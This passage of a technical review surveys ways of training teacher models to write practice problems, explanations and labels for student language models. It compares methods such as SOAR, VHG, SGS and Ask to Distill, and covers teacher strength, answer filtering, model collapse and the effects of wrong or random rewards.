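| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts | 12.4 | – |
| Hard problems + 128 from a teacher rewarded by solve rate | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Hard problems + SOAR's collection | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems + 128 human-written HARP problems | 23.0 | 8.7 |
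| Hard problems + 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Hard problems + all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

On MATH, SOAR's problems improved on direct training by 9.3 points, while four times as much sampling improved on it by 2.8. The problems provided about three-quarters of the benefit of the full human-written training set. On HARP they provided half of that benefit, but did better than 128 problems from HARP itself. The collections also helped on hard problems from OlympiadBench, which the teacher was not trained for. Pass@32 was 10.6 to 12.0 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for direct training.

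These students are still very weak on the hard problems. Their success rate on single attempts at MATH rose only from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. Results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.3 points for SOAR's collection and 7.4 for the extra sampling. The collections came only from runs that had reached several promotions, which could make the method look better than it is. This selection probably doesn't explain the results, however, because 128 new problems from each of the four trained teachers gave an average of 19.1 per cent.

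The trained teacher was no better at solving the hard problems than the model it started from, so writing practice problems that help a student learn to solve them is evidently a separate skill. The starting model already had some of this writing skill, since students trained on its problems sometimes did as well as SOAR's. Training the teacher mainly made good results more reliable.

### Wrong answers and lost variety

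Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the problems in SOAR's collections. It judged 63 per cent to be well-posed (64.6 in the paper's detailed breakdown), but only 32.8 per cent to have a fully correct solution. When the teacher was rewarded by solve rate instead, 55.5 per cent of its problems had correct solutions and a similar share, 63.5 per cent, were well-posed, but they helped the student less.

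Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem matters more than its answer for a student that has stopped improving. Their results show that a set with mostly wrong answers can help, but nobody corrected SOAR's answers and retrained the student, so we don't know whether correct answers would make a difference. Experiments that deliberately vary label noise are a better test. The percentages also depend on a single model judge.

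The two teachers differed more in variety. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For sets of 128 problems, the scores were:

| Source of problems | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.91 |
| SOAR teacher trained on HARP | 34.66 |
| SOAR teacher trained on MATH | 31.99 |
| SOAR's collections | 28.33 |
| Teacher rewarded by solve rate | 10.82 |

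(The paper's text gives 31.75 for the collections.) The teacher rewarded by solve rate ended up producing the equivalent of about eleven distinct ideas. Its problems became steadily less varied as its reward rose, which makes sense because one reliable type of problem is enough to earn a good score every time. A student learns less from 64 versions of one problem than from a varied set, so rewarding the teacher for the student's progress discourages repetition without a separate rule against it.

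One of the three teachers trained on solve rate produced problems that barely helped students on any of the three benchmarks. But these teachers had neither Absolute Zero's answer check nor R-Zero's repetition penalty, so the comparison shows that solve rate alone is a poor reward, but not how much those two simple additions would have narrowed the gap.

SOAR takes a lot of compute. Each teacher update requires sixteen short student runs. A full run used 32 data-centre GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to produce a few hundred problems at most. Training one student for the final test took about 96 GPU-hours, so even the control with four times the sampling used far less compute than SOAR. Longer direct training would probably not have helped, since the directly trained students got worse late in training. All the experiments used one 3B model, and a larger model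 might write better stepping stones or need them less.

### Difficulty after verification

The method of Lai and colleagues, VHG, keeps the cheaper solve-rate signal but makes it conditional on a check:

reward = V × (1 − solve rate)

Here V is 1 if the verifier accepts the problem and its answer, and 0 otherwise. A problem that the student never solves can therefore earn the full reward if it is valid.

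Integration is a good place to try this because checking an integral is much easier than finding one. The teacher can start from −1/x, multiply it by sin(ln|x|) and differentiate the product, which gives (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x². It then asks the student to integrate that expression. SymPy differentiates the teacher's answer and compares the result with the problem, so a wrong answer will almost never pass.

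The teacher first learned to write valid problems, then harder ones. In the first 50 steps of training, the share of its problems that had valid answers rose from 30.6 to 65.2 per cent, while the valid ones became slightly easier. Over the next 150 steps, the student's solve rate on valid problems fell from 42.0 to 17.6 per cent.

Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base as both teacher and student. After three rounds of their method, VHG, the student solved 51.0 per cent of competition-level integrals, up from 28.8. Ordinary GRPO reached 38.8 per cent, and R-Zero reached 31.9 in its first round and then declined. Most of VHG's gains also came in the first round. Averaged across all the integration problems, the student's score rose by 20.0, 2.9 and 0.8 points in the three rounds.

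For general mathematics, a model judge replaces SymPy. The student's average rose from 56.8 to 69.0 per cent in this setting, compared with 67.6 for ordinary GRPO and 66.2 for R-Zero's best round. The 1.4-point advantage over ordinary GRPO is small, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (0.9 to 1.9) excludes zero. The advantage over R-Zero is harder to interpret because VHG had example problems to build on, demonstrations from a stronger model, and stronger models (DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4) as judges, while R-Zero is meant to work without any of these.

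Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss subtle errors. Another weakness, which one of their sample problems shows, is that a near-copy of a hard problem earns the full reward if the judge accepts it. The original problem gives two facts about the angles of a triangle and asks for a third quantity. The new version adds that two of the sides are in the ratio 13 to 15. That ratio already follows from the two facts, so the answer is unchanged and the problem is, if anything, easier, but the student still failed every attempt.

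The formula also gives the highest reward for valid problems that the student never solves, which are of no immediate use because the student trains only on problems it solves in 10 to 90 per cent of its attempts. In the integration experiments, Lai and colleagues kept such problems in an archive and tested them again as the student improved. The first round of integration training took about 500 GPU-hours, which is well below what a SOAR run takes but still considerable.

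### When valid problems are useless

Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee useful problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The teacher only has to write a statement, and Lean checks any proof the student finds, so a statement the student has proved even once is certainly true.

Their method, SGS, starts with 3,323 theorems and aims to prove as many as possible. For each theorem that the student has not yet proved, the teacher writes a related but simpler statement. A third model, the Guide, scores how relevant the statement is to the theorem and how cleanly it is put. All three start from the same 7B model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The teacher's reward is:

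reward = solve-rate reward × Guide score

The solve-rate reward is 0 for statements that the student never proves and for the easiest 30 per cent of each batch. For the rest, it is 1 − solve rate. Multiplying it by the Guide score gives the reward before rescaling. A statement that the student proves in one of eight attempts, with a Guide score of 0.2, earns 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175, while one that it proves in four of eight, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

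When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the teacher gradually began to produce mostly long statements made of many alternatives joined by "or". To prove "A or B or C", the student needs to prove only one part, but it first has to work out which, so the teacher can make a statement harder just by adding parts. More than 80 per cent of the teacher's statements eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as those of the originals. This teacher produced more statements of suitable difficulty than the one with a Guide, yet its student proved fewer of the target theorems.

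The Guide's measured benefit was modest. Bailey and colleagues used fitted curves to project that the system would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so this 1.6-point difference is only just large enough to take seriously. Showing the teacher the unproved theorem mattered more. A teacher that wrote statements without seeing a target theorem, and without the Guide, did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A teacher that saw the targets but had fixed parameters helped until the student had mastered the kinds of statement that teacher could write.

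The full method had a projected ceiling 7 per cent higher than that of the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning. The 7B student also proved more theorems than the 671B version of the same model, but it had far more attempts. The larger model made four attempts at each theorem. The student made 6.3 million in total, or about 1,900 per target theorem if its practice on synthetic statements is included, and a theorem counted as proved if any attempt succeeded.

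The Guide also relied on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues read statements from a long trial run, looked for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions so that it would give statements with those flaws lower scores. They kept the Guide's parameters fixed during training, and they doubt that a fixed Guide will be enough for the hardest problems.

A reward based on solve rates can also fail because of the student. With one common training rule, the student's attempts at a problem became almost identical, so it solved most problems either every time or never. Nearly every problem earned the teacher zero reward, so the teacher had nothing to learn from. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the student only on its correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time.

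### Rewarding useful disagreement

All of these rewards require knowing whether the student's answers are right, at least on some set of real problems. On-policy distillation doesn't require this. The student writes an answer, a better model computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The questions need no reference answers, but the student gets the better model's feedback only on its answers to those questions.

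Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, train a copy of the student to write questions for this purpose. The teacher's role is therefore split between the question writer, which they train, and the better model, which stays fixed. They score each token of the student's answer as follows:

token score = min(disagreement / reference level, 1) × compatibility

Disagreement is how far the two models' probabilities differ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Compatibility is the total probability that the better model gives to the student's own leading candidates for the next token. In the coat problem, suppose the student has reached a price of $100 and is about to write the size of the cut. It gives the most probability to $20 and some to $25, which the better model strongly favors. Both factors are then high, and the feedback is useful. If the better model instead favored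 a word to which the student gave almost no probability, disagreement would be high but compatibility low. Training would then have little effect, because it adjusts only the student's leading candidates.

The reward for a whole question adds up the token scores:

reward = length factor × diversity factor × (sum of token scores) / L^α

L is the number of tokens in the student's answer. Sun and colleagues set α between 0 and 1. At 0, long answers would earn more simply for being long, and at 1, only the average score would count. The length factor falls as the answer approaches the maximum length. The diversity factor falls as more questions in the batch have similar wording, an idea taken from R-Zero.

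The table compares this method with distillation from existing questions and from questions that the student wrote without special training. Scores are benchmark averages in per cent.

| Student and subject | Before training | Untrained question writer | Existing questions | Ask to Distill | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 38.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
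| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, customer-service tasks | 14.4 | 37.3 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 |

In most rows, more of the gain comes from distillation on any questions than from training the question writer. The exceptions are the 7B mathematics student and the programming student, where training the question writer more than doubled the improvement. With two other pairs of programming models, the method still performed better but closed only 33 and 12 per cent of the gap to the better model.

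Sun and colleagues also tested whether their score predicts learning, using existing questions rather than generated ones. They gave the student a single update on each of 1,500 questions and measured how much closer it moved to the better model on a separate set. The rank correlation between this movement and the score was 0.75, which fell to 0.40 after they adjusted for answer length, solve rate and the student's uncertainty. Some correlation is expected because the score largely measures the distance between the two models. In a more demanding test, they ranked five groups of questions by score and compared the student's final accuracy after full training on each. Accuracy was 41.1 per cent for the lowest-scoring group, 43.5 for the second highest and 43.1 for the highest.

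The reward does not depend on the better model being right. If that model is confidently wrong about a question, or the question has no definite answer, the disagreement can still earn a high score. A filter removes questions with missing context or faulty notation, but no step checks that the rest are well-posed.

Repeating the whole process with the improved student helped little. In a programming experiment, the first round added 11.5 points and the next two together added 0.4, even though Sun and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from each round. They suggest that as the student comes to resemble the better model, questions that expose useful disagreement become harder to find.

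## How strong must the teacher be?

A teacher may have to write problems, answer them and explain the answers, and each job needs a different skill. In SOAR, for example, the teacher wrote problems that helped a student with tasks the teacher couldn't solve itself. Even so, developers tend to choose the best available problem solver as the teacher.

Of the teacher's tasks, writing problems seems to require the least strength. In *OpenThoughts*, the paper behind the OpenThoughts 3 dataset, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 7B student separately on questions from each of 62 sources. DeepSeek-R1, a 671B reasoning model, answered every question. The student averaged 58.8 per cent on mathematics benchmarks with the best model-written mathematics source and 58.5 with the best human-written one. Simple ways of generating questions often did as well as elaborate ones. However,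 Liang and colleagues suspect that the general-purpose 70B model that wrote the problems for SwS can't make them complex enough for the most challenging benchmarks.

### The best solver and the best teacher

Guha and colleagues also kept the questions fixed and changed the model that answered them. Each student trained on 31,600 examples, and the scores are average percentages across eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

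| Teacher | Student trained on code questions | Student trained on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was a better teacher on average than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 23 points higher on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The student that learned mathematics from DeepSeek-R1 was better at programming, though, scoring 14.9 per cent against 10.9 per cent for the student that learned it from QwQ-32B. The student that learned code from Phi-4 scored 0.5 per cent on programming, down from about 17 per cent before training. Such a large drop suggests a problem with the format or length of the answers more than with their correctness.

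Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, repeated the comparison with eleven teachers and five students. Every teacher answered the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times, and each student trained separately on each set of answers. The table shows some of the average scores, in per cent, on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
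|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 68.8 |

The 4B teacher matched or beat DeepSeek-R1 with four of the five students and was within 0.3 points of it with the fifth. Even Magistral-Small, the weakest solver of the eleven, taught the 7B student about as well as DeepSeek-R1. Most of the students are Qwen models, which may favour Qwen teachers, but the Llama student also learned most from the 4B Qwen model.

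Yang and colleagues propose a measure of how well a solution suits a student:

rank–surprisal ratio = sum of token ranks / sum of token surprisals

A token's rank is its place in the student's ordering of possible next tokens, and its surprisal is −ln(probability). The ratio is rank divided by surprisal, and lower is better. A token that the student ranks first with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 and, on its own, a ratio of 9.5. The student has little to learn from it. A second-ranked token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3 and a ratio of 0.9. A token ranked 500th, with a probability of 0.0001, has a ratio of 54. The measure therefore favours solutions that the student wouldn't usually write but whose tokens it still ranks highly. Its average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.86.

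*Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a more direct test, measuring how often the student can finish a correct solution when shown part of it.

### Small students and long explanations

A small model may be unable to use a very strong model's reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. They compared long, self-correcting solutions with short ones from a model of the same size, then solutions from a 72B teacher with solutions from a 3B teacher. These are some of the averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

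| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Long solutions were worse than short ones for students of up to 3B parameters and much better for the 32B student. The evidence for an effect of teacher size is weaker. The 3B student did no worse with the large teacher, and the 1.5B student lost 0.8 points, little more than a single AIME problem adds to the average. A small model specialised in mathematics lost less than a general one, so Li and colleagues suspect that missing subject knowledge is part of the cause. To reduce the loss, they mixed one part long solutions with four parts short ones, which raised the 3B student's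 score to 45.9 per cent.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments and added a missing baseline, the student before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually made the student worse, whichever teacher it learned from, so the original experiments mostly compared how much worse each teacher made it. They also used only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed a strong teacher's main advantage.

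Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points, and used every correct solution from each teacher. A large difference between teacher and student still did some harm. When they compared a 14B teacher with a 72B one, the smallest students learned more from the 14B teacher on eight of the eleven tasks where training helped. Long solutions caused this problem on only two of ten tasks. But when one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of that benefit came from the larger number of correct examples, not from better reasoning. These are mostly single runs on small test sets, so the counts are rough. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise checking first that training helps at all, then preferring the stronger teacher if the candidates differ a lot.

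### Whether to filter the teacher's answers

Guha and colleagues found little sign that removing incorrect examples helps. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, applied various filters and trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. Filtering with a GPT model as judge gave an average score of 40.0 per cent, compared with 41.6 for a random half of the answers and 41.9 for the whole set.

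Filtering by model-written tests didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini wrote a test program for each Python solution in a pool of 45,000 examples. A student trained on 16,000 examples filtered this way scored 36.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 38.5 per cent for one trained on 16,000 random examples. The student trained on filtered examples also did worse on the other two programming benchmarks. The tests may have been faulty or may have removed useful hard problems. The filter also didn't apply to non-Python examples.

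The result may not apply to larger students. On an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, verification lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 per cent but raised a 32B student's from 62.1 to 64.5. Guha and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning. In RLVR, a wrong reference answer reverses the reward, so there is more reason to filter.

Strict filtering can remove so much training data that the student does worse, even though the remaining data is better. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), researchers hand-picked solutions with sound reasoning for a task about dates. Students did 5 to 11 per cent better when trained on every solution with the right final answer, including those with faulty reasoning, than when trained on only the hand-picked ones.

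### Training a teacher to explain a known answer

A teacher that already has the answer only needs to explain it. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give the teacher both the problem and its solution, and reward it for explanations that a student can follow:

reward = understanding − λ × implausibility

The method measures the student's understanding by giving it the problem and the explanation, then recording the log-probability the student assigns to each token of the solution. The score is the average log-probability plus a multiple of the lowest one, so a single very unlikely token lowers the score noticeably even when the average is good. This term alone would reward an explanation of the coat problem that contained only "$75".

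The implausibility penalty, weighted by a constant λ, prevents that. At each token of the explanation, the method compares the probabilities of the teacher, which has seen the solution, with those of the student, which has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. The penalty is the average difference plus a multiple of the largest. If the explanation abruptly states "$75" before the student has worked out the answer, the student gives it a low probability and the teacher loses reward.

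Cetin and colleagues trained a 7B teacher on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, with another 7B model as the student. They then fine-tuned new students on the teacher's explanations and compared them with students trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems, after another model had tidied up those solutions. Scores are average percentages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

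| Student | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 7B teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 examples | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B, 17,000 examples | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B, 1,000 examples | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B, 17,000 examples | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

A 7B model taught a 32B model better than DeepSeek-R1 did, although one AIME problem accounts for more than half of the difference in the last row.

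Another of their experiments separates explaining from solving more cleanly. They trained a second teacher, the solver, from the same 7B model but rewarded it for correct answers, as is usual. Students trained on one teacher's output and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. The explainer's students scored 50.5 per cent and the solver's scored 38.6 per cent. When GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the solver's output, the score of the solver's students rose only to 43.9 per cent.

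The method needs a solution from another source, and the reward doesn't depend on whether that solution is right. If the teacher were given $80 as the answer to the coat problem, it would earn its reward for making $80 seem plausible.

### Training a teacher to continue a student's reasoning

In on-policy distillation, the teacher must also be able to give useful feedback even after the student has made a mistake. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting off a 1.7B student's attempts at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of their length and having a 4B teacher finish them. The teacher couldn't delete anything the student had written.

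They compared three versions of the teacher: the original, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to solve problems from the start, and one trained to reach the right answer from the student's partial attempts. The last two columns show the student's score after distillation. In the "with handoffs" column, the teacher also took over briefly at selected points in the student's attempts. All figures are average percentages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

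| Teacher | Solving alone | Continuing | Student | Student, with handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 53.7 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Trained to solve | 61.6 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| Trained to continue | 60.2 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 47.7 |

Ordinary training made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving problems but did not improve its students. Training on partial attempts produced a slightly weaker solver but better students. This second teacher's advantage over the ordinarily trained one held across three repetitions with handoffs, and it also helped a 0.6B student whose attempts it had never seen.

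He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, examined when a teacher's help is useful. They took 30,000 steps from a 1.7B student's attempts, replaced each with a step from a 4B teacher, and let the student finish from there 128 times. In failed attempts, the teacher's step raised the student's chance of success by an average of 6.4 percentage points, while the student's own step lowered it by 2.1. In successful attempts, the student's own step added 3.2 points and the teacher's only 0.7. Sorting attempts by outcome produces part of this contrast, because successful attempts tend to be the ones in which the student's steps happened to be good. Still, a developer who pushes the student towards the teacher at every step will sometimes replace good reasoning with worse.

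Choosing the most confident of several teachers doesn't solve the problem, since, as *Compatibility Matters* (2026) points out, it may be confidently wrong.

### Can a weaker model label answers for a stronger one?

The developers of the strongest model have no better model to supply reference answers. In SwS, Liang and colleagues tried to imitate this situation by having a "weak" teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, label the answers for a Qwen2.5-7B student that had already been through a trial run of reinforcement learning.

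The method relies on the difficulty filter to catch wrong labels. According to Liang and colleagues, the student rarely makes the same mistake as the teacher, so its measured solve rate on a mislabelled problem is close to zero and the filter discards the problem. A wrong label could still get through if both models often make the same mistake.

After training, the student scored higher than both the teacher and its own earlier version on GSM8K, AIME 2024 and six of the seven MATH topics. On AIME 2024 it scored 17.5 per cent, up from 13.8 before training, while the teacher scored 7.2.

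However, the teacher outscored the student on GSM8K and on six of the seven MATH topics, with a 10.2-point lead in counting and probability, although Liang and colleagues describe the student as generally better. The student led only on AIME 2024 and in geometry, where it improved by just 0.7 points. The experiment therefore supports using a specialist to label answers in subjects where it is stronger than the student, but provides much less evidence about using a teacher that is weaker in every subject.

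### When no model can answer or check

Every method that improves on its teacher has some source of information about correctness. Cetin and colleagues give their teacher the solution, and Ma and colleagues reward theirs for matching a reference answer. Even SOAR, whose teacher wrote mostly wrong answers, measured the student's progress on real problems with known answers.

A reliable check, such as the Lean proof checker, can replace a known answer. Models can then keep trying until an attempt passes, and that attempt becomes training data. If no attempt passes, easier related problems may lead to a first success.

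Without a known answer or a way to check solutions, a pipeline can't tell a correct solution from a mistake that its models share. Developers can sometimes avoid this by building a problem from its answer, as VHG's teacher did with integrals. Otherwise, an experiment or a human expert has to supply the missing information.

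## How much harm do wrong answers in the training data do?

A pipeline without a reliable check will train the student on some wrong answers. The more harm those answers do, the more effort checking deserves. Experimental results on the amount of harm seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in the training method, the kind of error and the baseline.

### Model collapse and selection

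The best-known risk of unchecked synthetic data is model collapse. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) define collapse as a model trained on synthetic data doing worse than the model that generated the data. They argue that developers should use a verifier to select synthetic data rather than avoid synthetic data.

Their first example is a small model that predicts the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, which any linear algebra program can compute exactly. After training on 200,000 correct examples, the model predicted them to within 1 per cent for 20.2 per cent of new matrices. It often produced a right answer when given more attempts, but its own probabilities were a poor guide to which answer was right. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right 60.4 per cent of the time, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right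 only 19.2 per cent of the time.

To measure how well a verifier selects, Feng and colleagues calculate a breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/ϕ)

Here ϕ is the share of correct answers that the verifier keeps, and ψ is the share of wrong answers that it keeps. A perfect verifier has a p* of 1, and random selection has a p* of 0.5. Feng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with two possible labels and unlimited data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below p* and gets every label wrong if it is above. The error rate is below p* exactly when most of the accepted labels are correct.

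The model judge from the MATH-500 comparison, for example, keeps 83.8 per cent of correct answers and 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its p* is about 0.71. It could cope with a teacher that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but not one that is wrong 80 per cent of the time. The threshold is only a rough guide for mathematics, because a problem can have many different wrong answers, whereas a question with two labels has only one.

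In the main eigenvalue experiment, Feng and colleagues trained new models on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. Without verification, even the largest dataset produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. With the largest dataset, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts about 54 per cent of wrong answers. In theory, this point should equal the generator's error rate, which would be about 0.8 going by the accuracy above. The new models may have tolerated more errors than predicted because many "wrong" answers were close to correct. Two-thirds of the generator's answers were within 2 per cent of the truth.

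The second experiment used news summaries, which have no single correct answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They trained new models on summaries selected in four ways and scored them by word overlap with the human versions:

| Selection | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | Worse than the generator with equal data; nearly as good with more |
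| Summaries the generator itself found most probable | Better than the generator |
| Summaries a better summariser, Llama-3, found most probable | About the same as random |
| Oracle: summaries closest to the human ones | Best; the top eighth beat training on all the human summaries |

The oracle needs the summaries that synthetic data is meant to replace, and it selects by the same measure as the test. The more practical finding is that the model that wrote better summaries was worse at selecting examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favoured examples that were easy to learn. Self-selection also drew on articles that the generator hadn't trained on, which gave the new model new information.

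Both experiments used supervised training. Their results are consistent with the OpenThoughts finding that filtering a strong teacher's answers barely helped, since a filter has few wrong answers to remove if most of the answers are already right.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that wrong reference answers did much less damage in RLVR than one would expect, given that they can reverse the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five reward rules. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

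| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| It matches a common answer that is labelled wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third rule, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems whose most common answer disagreed with the reference answer. Wrong labels gave about five-sixths of the gain from correct ones. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from the wrong and random rewards, or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, the correct reward did clearly better even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

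Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing Python, which it does in 65 per cent of its solutions although it can't run the code. Its solutions that contain Python are more accurate than the rest. Training made the habit more common with every reward except correct labels, which increased it at first and then reduced it. Forcing each answer to begin with a statement that it will use Python raised the score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. The habit doesn't explain the whole effect, because when Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping but the wrong labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500.

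A coin-toss reward does not depend on correctness, so it is harder to see how it could strengthen a useful habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20 per cent rise, a token with a probability of 0.5 can reach 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Runs without clipping did not reliably improve, although their results varied widely.

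Others dispute this explanation:

- Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark it completed none. When Wu and colleagues trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady gains.
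- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach a model anything, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They suggest that a stronger model suffers less from random rewards because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.
- Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, gave two versions of an OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, exactly the same answers and the same random rewards. On synthetic arithmetic, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points from one set of answers and 4.5 from the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6.

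Mao and colleagues used new problems and trained both versions on identical answers, so neither contamination nor answer quality can be the full explanation. What the model has already learned must also matter. The gains were also erratic, with one run rising from 13.5 to 80 per cent, far above the average. Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards are unreliable therefore still holds. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

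A student model's improvement after training on synthetic data is weak evidence that the labels were right. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a random or otherwise meaningless reward as a control.

### Testing labels that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that eight of a sample of 20 labels that Shao and colleagues had treated as wrong were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one stored reference answer, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer.

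They cleaned the dataset in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A symbolic checker removed any "wrong" label that matched one of them.
3. GPT-5 judged the remaining labels, to catch equivalent answers that the checker had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 labels by hand, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

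The last sample contained no errors, so the remaining error rate is below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The cleaning removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. A mistake by GPT-5 Pro would do little harm, since it could only remove a label that was in fact wrong.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. With every label wrong, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another school competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. The drop in score, averaged over five benchmarks, grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent. Five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy labels, failed to recover the lost points when half the labels were wrong.

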